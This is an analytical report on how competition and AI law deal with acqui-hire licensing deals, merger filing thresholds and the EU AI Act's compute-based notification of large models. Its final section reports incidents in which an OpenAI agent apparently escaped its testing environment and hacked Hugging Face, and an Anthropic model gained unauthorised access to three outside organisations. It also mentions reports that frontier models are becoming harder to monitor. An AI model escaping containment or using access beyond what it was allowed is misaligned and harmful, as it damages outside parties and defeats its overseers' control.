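Large technology companies had made several deals of this kind, licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its key staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million for access to its models and hired most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI that summer. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. A month later Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf on a non-exclusive basis and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and its research team. Another company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf.

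The deals have not always gone well for the start-ups. Scale AI lost many customers, including Google, its largest, because they saw it as part of a competitor. It cut 200 jobs within weeks of its deal.

Authorities have disagreed about whether such deals are mergers. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. The main exception is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which the British authority examined as a merger and cleared on the merits. Brazil used a discretionary power to order a review of the deal because it considered it an acquisition in substance, despite its unusual form. In the United States, the FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft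 had tried to avoid a merger review, and the Justice Department has been examining the same question about Google and Character.AI.

### Ordinary contracts or evasion

Nvidia's defenders can say that both of its contracts were ordinary, since competitors routinely license technology to one another and engineers can change jobs without asking the government. According to The Next Web, Nvidia's position is that it did not acquire Groq, because the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists and its engineers were free to leave. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system working "to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers".

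Treating such deals as mergers would also be difficult in practice, because companies would need to know how many engineers they could hire alongside a licence before the deal counted as a merger. The EU's Court of Justice insisted in the GRAIL case that companies must be able to tell easily whether they have to file, and here they could not. Vaithyanathan, who wants regulators to be able to step in earlier, concedes that a standard broad enough to catch dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment. Engineers could also suffer if they had to wait out a waiting period before taking a better job.

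The senators' case rests on what happened to Groq. Other companies may still be able to license its technology, but a licence is worth much less to them now that the people who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. The letter to Huang also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips and that the talks ended after Nvidia's deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia.

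Nvidia has made similar deals with other companies. It licensed technology from Enfabrica, which makes equipment to connect AI chips, in September 2025, and later paid the AI start-up Poolside $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff. Nvidia already knew what a merger review involved, because it had waited for officials in Brussels to review its much smaller purchase of Run:ai.

The price is the most persuasive evidence that Nvidia bought more than a licence. Even $17 billion is a lot to pay for technology that Nvidia's competitors may also license. It makes more sense if Nvidia was also paying for Groq's team or to weaken Groq. But the price is better evidence that the deal harmed competition than that Nvidia had to file, because the HSR Act covers only acquisitions and a company can harm competition without making one.

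Rule 801.90 does not remove this difficulty. The Justice Department would need something like Canon and Toshiba's admission to prove that Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a filing. Nvidia could answer that a licence was quicker and simpler than a purchase, and that avoiding a long review was only one of several advantages. Internal emails might settle the question of purpose either way.

Even then, the government would have to prove that the deal was in substance an acquisition. Canon's options and MS Holding's voting shares were parts of the purchase of a whole company. Nvidia has no known right to take over the rest of Groq or to vote its shares. To treat the licence as a purchase, officials would have to count the technology and the staff together as assets that Nvidia acquired. That is reasonable for a start-up whose value lies mostly in its designs and the people who make them. But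 no American court seems to have taken that view of a deal like this, and a non-exclusive licence would be a hard first case because Groq kept the technology too.

On the known facts, Nvidia therefore has the better argument about the filing, though the senators are probably right about the effect on Groq. The FTC or Congress could do more about such deals by defining them in advance. For example, they could require a company to file if it paid more than the usual threshold for a licence and hired more than a set share of the start-up's staff within a year. Companies could check both numbers themselves, though some would no doubt hire just below the limit. Congress might have to write the rule, because it is unclear how broadly the FTC can interpret the word "assets".

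European law has a similar gap. The EU Merger Regulation applies only to deals that bring a lasting change of control, and The Next Web points out that neither a licence nor a round of hiring obviously amounts to one. National call-in powers help only if the authority can treat the deal as a merger.

### What Nvidia could owe

On 9 September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny of its deal with Groq. Méndez, summarising the report, writes that the department opened the inquiry shortly after the companies announced the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The department might seek a fine but would probably not require Nvidia to undo the deal.

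If Nvidia did have to file, the maximum fine would be roughly $13.7 million, or 0.07% of $20 billion, based on $53,088 a day for the 259 days between the announcement and the newspaper report. (The government would count from the day the deal took effect, which may have been later.) If Nvidia settled for just under 40% of the maximum, as Canon, the oil companies and KKR did, it would pay about $5 million. Groq could owe the same amount, as Toshiba did. No company would give up a deal of this size to avoid such a penalty, so the inquiry matters mainly because it could affect whether others have to report licence-and-hire deals in future.

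Two of Groq's former investors have also sued its directors and a former officer in Delaware, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They allege that the defendants handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a proper effort to get the best price. Nvidia is not a defendant, and the suit is about how the investors were treated rather than competition. But if the case goes ahead, Groq may have to produce documents about why it chose a licence instead of a sale, and the Justice Department would want to read them.

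## The 2001 rise in the US threshold: what happened to mergers that no longer had to be reported

A change in American law provides broader evidence than a few large cases such as Canon's and Nvidia's of how often companies structure deals around the filing rules. In February 2001 the minimum size of a reportable deal rose from $15 million to $50 million, exempting well over a thousand deals a year. Economists treat this as a natural experiment because mergers slightly above the new minimum still had to be reported. Investigations of the exempt mergers almost stopped, and mergers between companies in the same industry became more common than they would otherwise have been.

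### What Congress changed

The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2001) lists several changes Congress made at once. Congress raised the reporting minimum, dropped an alternative test based on buying 15% of a company, and made deals above $200 million reportable regardless of the companies' size. It also raised the filing fee for deals of $100 million or more. The legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same. The agencies could still sue to stop an exempt deal, but they had to learn about it some other way, perhaps from a newspaper or an unhappy customer.

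Companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal 2000, the last full year under the old rules, and 2,376 in fiscal 2001, according to the FTC and Justice Department (2002). By fiscal 2003 the number had fallen 79% from its 2000 level, to 1,014 (FTC and Justice Department, 2004). But the economy was also slowing, and the agencies' *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2002* attributes part of the drop to a general decline in mergers.

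### The fall in investigations

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann separated the two causes by comparing the newly exempt mergers with those large enough to be reportable throughout. He combined the agencies' counts with a commercial database of more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. The yearly averages come from his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018).

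| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings for newly exempt mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Filings for larger mergers | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of newly exempt mergers | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger mergers | 286 | 250 |
| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

The agencies investigated about 7.5% of the smaller mergers in the database before the change and fewer than 1% afterwards. The rate for larger mergers stayed just under 20%, so the drop occurred because the agencies were no longer notified of the small mergers, not because they had lost interest in mergers generally.

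### More mergers within the same industry

Wollmann then examined whether companies changed their behaviour. He counted a merger as horizontal, meaning between competitors, if both companies had the same four-digit industry code. Merging competitors have the most to fear from a review, so they should respond most strongly to its removal.

Mergers of all kinds became less common after 2000, so Wollmann first measured how newly exempt horizontal mergers changed compared with other newly exempt mergers. He then made the same comparison for larger deals, which still had to be reported, in case industries were consolidating anyway. Among deals of up to $150 million, newly exempt horizontal mergers rose by 293 a year relative to other newly exempt mergers. The equivalent figure for reportable deals was 58. The difference, 235 extra mergers a year, is the estimated effect of the exemption. Including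 the largest deals in the comparison raises the estimate to 324.

The version limited to smaller deals gives an increase of about 21%. This percentage is probably safer to rely on than a comparison of raw counts. Mergers across industries outnumber horizontal ones by about two to one, so a downturn removes more of them, which can inflate the raw comparison.

Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to weaker deterrence. Companies usually don't propose a merger that they expect officials to block, and the exemption removed that expectation. If he is right, merger review deters many more mergers than the dozen or so that the agencies block each year.

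The main objection is that nobody knows whether the extra mergers did any harm. Stapp (2019) points out in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that industry codes are much broader than real markets. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart have the same code but do not compete. He cites research on 80 price-fixing indictments, in 52 of which the coded industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market.

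Broad industry codes make the results less precise, but they do not explain why same-industry mergers rose relative to other mergers only among newly exempt deals. It is harder to answer Stapp's other argument, that companies may have been avoiding the cost and delay of a review, or a mistaken challenge to a harmless merger. Wollmann accepted that his findings "do not on their own advocate for one policy over another".

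The 2019 study also left out deals with no published price, which make up about 60% of mergers. In a 2023 follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that horizontal mergers became more common relative to other mergers in this group too. By 2011, deals with undisclosed prices had also become nearly 50% more common relative to those with disclosed prices. Law firms had been warning clients that announcing an exempt merger could alert the authorities, so some companies probably kept quiet on purpose.

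Wollmann worked out many of the missing prices from buyers' annual accounts. If a company reported spending $40 million on acquisitions in a year and bought only one business, that business must have cost $40 million. Most of the prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the old rules would have covered most of these deals.

### Dialysis patients

Wollmann's study of kidney dialysis provides the evidence of harm that the 2019 paper lacked. Patients use a nearby clinic because they need treatment several times a week. A clinic may be worth only $3 million to $5 million, so a company can buy its only local competitor without filing. Clinics compete mainly on quality because Medicare, the government health insurance programme, sets most prices.

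Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examines about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them reportable. The FTC prevented about 300 of these changes by requiring buyers to give up clinics. When a reportable deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC did this in close to 90% of cases. The rate for exempt deals was near zero, even when the buyer gained a monopoly.

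Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition. Survival rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 86% to 84%, and hospitalisation rates rose from 64% to 68%. Both had been stable before the purchases.

Dialysis chains often change the staffing and drugs at clinics they buy, which could harm patients even if competition stayed the same. But Wollmann compared these purchases with other takeovers, including ones that barely affected competition, so the general effects of joining a chain should largely cancel out.

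He estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from patients living longer, and cost the government $10 million. The benefit estimate depends on his model of the industry and the dollar value he assigns to a year of life, and the cost estimate excludes what companies would have spent on filing. If each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had cost $100,000 to report, the total would have been $200 million, about a tenth of the estimated benefits.

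Dialysis is an unusually favourable case for a low threshold because the markets are tiny and the patients are frail. Research on hospital mergers, by contrast, has found no difference, on average, between the price effects of reported and unreported deals.

### Drug projects that end after a takeover

Much of the evidence on killer acquisitions, which worried the European Commission when it took up the GRAIL case, comes from the drug industry. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way.

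Projects bought by an overlapping company were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects bought by other drug companies. The drop was concentrated where few drugs competed and the buyer's own patent had years left to run, which is when a buyer has most to protect. The economists found no sign that the projects had been failing before the sale. Buyers also didn't seem to want the scientists, since only 22% of the inventors went to work for them. The economists estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

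Drug start-ups usually have too few assets to meet the size-of-person test, so their sales are reportable only above a higher threshold than the $50 million one. That higher threshold was $200 million in 2001 and has since risen. Among purchases within 5% of it, overlapping ones clustered just below the threshold, while others did not.

Only 1.8% of the drug projects in deals just below the threshold reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those just above it. Buyers or their successors discontinued 94.6% of the projects just below the threshold and 83.3% of those just above it. To check whether slightly cheaper drugs might just be worse, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the test around an invented threshold of $150 million and found no comparable gap.

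This is good evidence that some buyers avoided review, but it does not justify suspicion of every start-up purchase, because more than 90% of the acquisitions were not killer acquisitions by the same estimate. *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (Barnett 2023) argues that regulators adopted the theory too quickly and that the resulting proposals would seriously hinder start-up sales. Cunningham and colleagues also call the overall effect on society ambiguous, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start new drug projects.

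### Pricing a deal below the threshold

Deals bunch below the threshold in other industries as well. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart studied American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more than expected just below the amounts that trigger review (summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

Some deals would bunch at $50 million even if nobody were avoiding a filing, because negotiators like round numbers. Wollmann's database contains 293 deals at exactly $50 million and fewer than a dozen in each of the $100,000 bands on either side. A deal at exactly $50 million was also exempt, so one cannot tell from the price alone whether the companies chose it to avoid a filing or because it was round. Wollmann doubted that many companies would adjust their prices to avoid a filing, since the law forbids it.

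Kepler and his colleagues give good evidence that round numbers don't explain the bunching of deals just below the threshold. The threshold has changed every year since 2005, usually to an amount that isn't round, and the bunching moved with it. They found no bunching around the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which are exempt at any price. AI developers close to a compute threshold may be similarly tempted to stay just below it.

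Companies appear to keep the price down through the terms of their contracts. Deals just below the threshold more often include earn-outs, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs and leave more room for judgement about what a deal is worth. The buyer is also more likely to keep the target's chief executive and extend its directors' insurance, so the managers who negotiated the deal benefit even though the owners accept a lower price.

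The bunching is stronger among companies in the same industry, particularly in the same state and in concentrated industries, where a review is most likely to cause trouble. This suggests that companies aren't doing it just to save a fee and a month's wait. Competitors' share prices rose after such deals, as *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* also found. Investors might expect higher prices for the industry's products, or think the competitors will be bought next. Kepler and his colleagues also found that retail prices rose after these deals, which is more direct evidence of harm. They found no such increases after similar deals that went through review.

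### Unreported purchases by five technology companies

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over details of acquisitions they had not reported between 2010 and 2019. In September 2021 it announced that the five companies had made 616 such acquisitions worth at least $1 million each. According to Hogan Lovells' *Scope of the FTC's study on non-HSR reported acquisitions*, the annual number peaked in 2014 but stayed above its early-decade levels in each of the next five years.

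Axios' *FTC releases findings on how Big Tech eats little tech* (2021) reports that 94 of the purchases, or 15%, were above the dollar threshold. The companies did not necessarily break the law, because other exemptions may have applied. Some of the targets were probably too small to meet the size-of-person test.

In 79% of the purchases the buyer promised deferred or conditional pay to founders and key employees, and nearly 77% included non-compete clauses. The buyers evidently valued the staff highly, as Nvidia did at Groq. But the FTC did not name the companies involved in each deal or determine whether any purchase had harmed competition, so the study mainly shows how many purchases take place without being reported to the agencies.

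### The cost of a lower threshold

Most of the deals that Congress exempted from filing were harmless. Of the 1,732 a year, about 135 had led to an investigation. If both companies in each deal filed, and each filing took the 37 hours that the FTC later estimated for its old form, the change saved roughly 128,000 hours of work a year. It also saved buyers about $78 million a year in fees, at $45,000 a deal.

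Reviews of larger deals rarely find a problem either. National Law Review's *Annual HSR Report* (2026) counts 2,006 reported deals in fiscal 2025, 41 second requests and 18 enforcement actions. But these figures leave out the harmful mergers that companies never proposed because they expected a review. Choosing the best threshold would require estimating how many such mergers there were across the whole economy and how much harm each would have done. Wollmann has made these estimates only for dialysis.

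The right amount probably also differs between industries. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that were more and less affected by the 2001 change, using the two decades that followed. It links the change to more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, but finds very different responses in manufacturing and services. It also finds a shift towards larger deals, which is hard to explain if companies simply switched to small purchases to avoid review.

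Some economists would change what the threshold measures instead. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (2024) estimates that companies would report about 263 more deals a year, worth $33 billion, if the threshold counted the target's intangible assets, such as software and patents. More than half of these deals would be horizontal. *Serial acquisitions* examines a trigger based on the combined value of a buyer's successive purchases. For the large technology companies, this trigger would mostly add deals that are now too small to report or have no known price.

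Wollmann suggests a short, simple form for small deals, which would let Congress lower the threshold without making the buyer of a single clinic fill out the same paperwork as the buyer of an oil company.

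## The EU AI Act: notification of large AI models without a waiting period

The EU AI Act has a rough counterpart to the short form that Wollmann suggests for small mergers. Since August 2025, companies that train very large AI models for the European market have had to notify the European Commission. The notice needs little more than one number and an explanation of how the company worked it out. The company can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can step in afterwards, and since 2 August 2026 it can fine companies that break the rules.

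### Article 51: the presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is a provider under the Act, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most capable models, known as systemic-risk models, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

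Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider would find that hard to judge alone, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test unless its provider shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability that providers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

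The Commission can itself change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The turnover thresholds for EU mergers, by contrast, have not changed since 2004.

### Which compute counts

For many language models, providers can use a rule of thumb from the guidelines: training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens gives

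6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 2% over the threshold. With 16.6 trillion tokens the result would be 9.96 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach. In one example, the European Commission takes the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that the chip reaches half of it. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would finish the 17-trillion-token run in about 24 days.

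Either way, the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP might actually use 1.17 × 10^25. Turnover in audited accounts leaves much less room for judgement. The American mergers priced just below the filing threshold suggest that some companies will use any such room to stay below a threshold.

The main training run is only part of the total computation. Recital 111 of the Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used to improve the model before deployment, and the guidelines explain what that includes.

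| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if the provider discards most of it | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate (distillation) |
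| Anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Experiments from which only the researchers learn |

These rules can determine whether the provider of a model near the threshold must notify. Suppose the provider trains its 100-billion-parameter model on only 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then has the model generate 5 trillion tokens of training text, keeps the best tenth and trains on that. Generating text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it, so the generation adds 1 × 10^24 FLOP and the extra training 0.3 × 10^24. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, and the provider must notify. If it could leave out the discarded text, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

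The guidelines also prevent a provider from avoiding notification by splitting later training into several runs. They treat everything the provider does to a model after the main run, before or after release, as part of the same model. This partly serves the same purpose as the American anti-avoidance rule applied to Canon and Toshiba, but does not require officials to prove a motive.

Distillation is a bigger gap. A company could train a huge model without releasing it, then sell a smaller one trained on its outputs, and not have to count the compute used to train the huge model. It would still have to count the compute used to generate private examples for the smaller model, but that may be a small fraction of the total.

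Another company that modifies a finished model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. As an indicative threshold, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the first example, that is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or further training on nearly 6 trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large.

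### Article 52: two weeks from knowing

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The current text is on the Commission's official page, *Article 52*.

A provider will usually know that its model will pass the compute threshold before the model does so. Companies reserve chips and plan budgets well before they train a large model, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. A provider "knows" once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. If the first estimate is too low to require a notice, the provider must keep track of its compute and notify if its forecast rises enough to require one.

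A company that decides on the 17-trillion-token plan on 1 March must therefore notify by 15 March, perhaps before training starts. If it releases the model in September, the Commission gets almost six months' warning. That is much longer than the 25 working days of an ordinary merger review, although the Commission has no model to examine for much of that time.

Merging companies have their own reason to file promptly, but an AI provider can go ahead whether or not it has notified, so only the deadline makes it notify early. A provider can miss that deadline without breaking any other rule, as merging companies could under the EU's old one-week deadline. It would therefore be harder for a provider to complain, as Altice did, of being fined twice for the same conduct.

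The notice is short. It must include the estimated compute to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describe how the provider calculated it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send it to a dedicated e-mail address at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The notice takes far less work than a full merger form, but from the notice alone, officials learn that a large model is coming and very little about what it might do.

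The duty to notify also doesn't cover every systemic-risk model. A model that matches the most advanced ones is in that category however little compute it took to train. But until the European Commission adopts further criteria, it treats a notice as required only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when someone makes a large enough modification to an existing systemic-risk model. A provider that found a much more efficient way to train could therefore have the category's other duties without having to notify the Commission.

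### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

When a provider sends its notice, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this itself. The European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add technical details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. It then decides whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption of systemic risk into question. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first show the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond.

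Safeguards do not help a provider argue that its model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. A model that could help someone make a weapon remains a systemic-risk model even if the provider has trained it to refuse such requests. The Commission treats safeguards as part of what the provider must do for such a model. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could escape supervision by promising to do what the supervision is meant to check.

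A better argument is that the model is no longer near the frontier. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as models improve. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The argument might succeed for a model trained with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP if newer models clearly outperformed it, but it would be hard to make for a model at fifty times the threshold.

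Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its decision, and the model stays in the category until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. Meanwhile, the provider has all the duties that come with the category, but it can still release the model. After the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been wrong.

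### Designating a model that nobody notified

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk in two situations, one of which is when the provider should have notified it and did not. The duties for systemic-risk models then apply from the day the model met the condition that required notification, so the provider may already have been breaking them for months. The Commission can also fine the provider for the missing notice.

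In the second case, the model is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The duties start only when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

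This power to designate models resembles a call-in power, but it creates less uncertainty for companies than the Commission's attempt to review Illumina's purchase of GRAIL did, because the Act explicitly provides for it. A provider that is unexpectedly designated has new duties from that day, but it does not have to stop selling its model or undo anything it has already done.

The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

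### The Act beside the Merger Regulation

| | EU Merger Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The companies' turnover | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP |
| Deadline | None, but companies must file before they implement the deal | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will |
| Standstill | Until the Commission clears the deal | None |
| Review | 25 working days, plus 90 or more for an in-depth review; if the Commission misses its deadline, the deal is cleared | No fixed stages or time limit; the Commission decides whether to examine the model |
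| Maximum fine | 10% of turnover, or 1% for wrong information | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Below the threshold | The Commission needs a referral from a member state | The Commission can designate the model itself |

The AI Act is in some ways closer to the FTC's programme of 1969 to 1974, which required notice but no waiting period, than to modern merger control. But the Commission is in a stronger position than the FTC was, because it can fine a provider that does not answer and can demand changes to a model after its release.

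### What the Commission can do after a release

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. None of these powers depends on how long the model has been on sale, and none automatically suspends a release.

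The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out how the evaluations work. Officials can ask for the model's source code and weights (its trained parameters), and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider turn off logging that would record the tests, a sensible precaution because a provider that knew the tests could prepare its next model to pass them. An outside expert must disclose any contracts with the provider from at least the previous 12 months.

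The nearest thing to a standstill in the same regulation is the Commission's power, in urgent cases, to prevent a provider from making a model available while it investigates. The Commission must first find evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. Merging companies must wait by default, but an AI provider can release its model unless the Commission finds a reason to stop it, which it must do quickly if the release is only days away.

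A late intervention may be enough for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, because the provider can shut it off. It is much less useful if the provider has published the weights, since anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not for systemic-risk models. They can still publish those models without waiting, and Rodino's remark about unscrambling an omelet applies at least as well to recalling published weights as to undoing a completed merger.

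The European Commission considers a model released, or on the market, once customers can use it through an app, a website or a programming interface, or can download it. It also counts a model used only inside the company if the model is essential for providing a service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. So a provider could not avoid the Act simply by keeping its best model in-house and selling what the model produces.

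### Article 101: the fines

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the offences, which include giving wrong or incomplete information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure the Commission requested under Article 93. The maximum fine for every offence is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

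| Worldwide turnover | Cap under the AI Act | 10% cap for mergers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €10 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €2 billion |

The maximum fine under the AI Act is at least €15 million, which is more than the merger-law maximum for any company with turnover below €150 million. For a company with turnover of €100 million, the fine could reach 15% of annual turnover. Above €150 million the merger-law maximum is higher, and from €500 million upwards it is more than three times as high.

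The AI Act's cap on fines for misleading the authority, however, is three times that of merger law. The higher cap is appropriate because the AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it. In merger cases the Commission can also ask customers and competitors, who know the market, whereas few people outside a company know how much compute it used.

Actual fines may be far below these limits, as Altice's were. The Commission may reduce the fine for an AI provider that has followed the official code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's requirements. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuous, the five years start when it ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the regulation.

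### A year without penalties

The duty to notify took effect a year before the fines did. Providers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that providers of models on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the year in between, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel therefore existed for only two of the twelve months it was supposed to cover.

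The AI Office spent the year in technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects them to continue or even intensify now that it has formal powers, which it would use where dialogue is not sufficient. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Those that have not can expect more requests for information, because the Office knows less about how they comply.

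Merging companies also talk to officials informally, but they must satisfy the Commission before they can close the deal. An AI provider that has already released its model loses little by answering slowly, at least until the Commission threatens a formal step.

The Office is also small. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A team this size could easily delay releases if every large model had to wait for clearance, which is one practical reason not to require a standstill.

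### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could help uncover a model that its provider failed to notify, much as an anonymous complaint drew attention to Canon's purchase.

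The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that not all developers of the most advanced models had received questions, because the Office was already in close contact with some of them. The questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

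If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores the second. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

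Those incidents happened over the summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating them. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews report.

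The companies may have a good defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. The Commission can answer that the Act does cover some activity before release, since Article 52 requires providers to notify some models before training is finished. The Commission's guidelines also start a model's "lifecycle" at the main training run and list cyberattacks and model theft among the serious incidents that providers must report.

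The Commission's case looks strong if an agent ran on a model that was already on sale, or on a later version from the same training run, because the Commission's guidelines treat all these versions as one model. If the model was entirely new and had never been released, the wording of the exemption favours the companies. The Illumina case also gives the Commission reason to be careful about reading its powers broadly.

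By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a designation, a fine or formal proceedings that could lead to one, and the number of providers that had notified a model was not publicly known.

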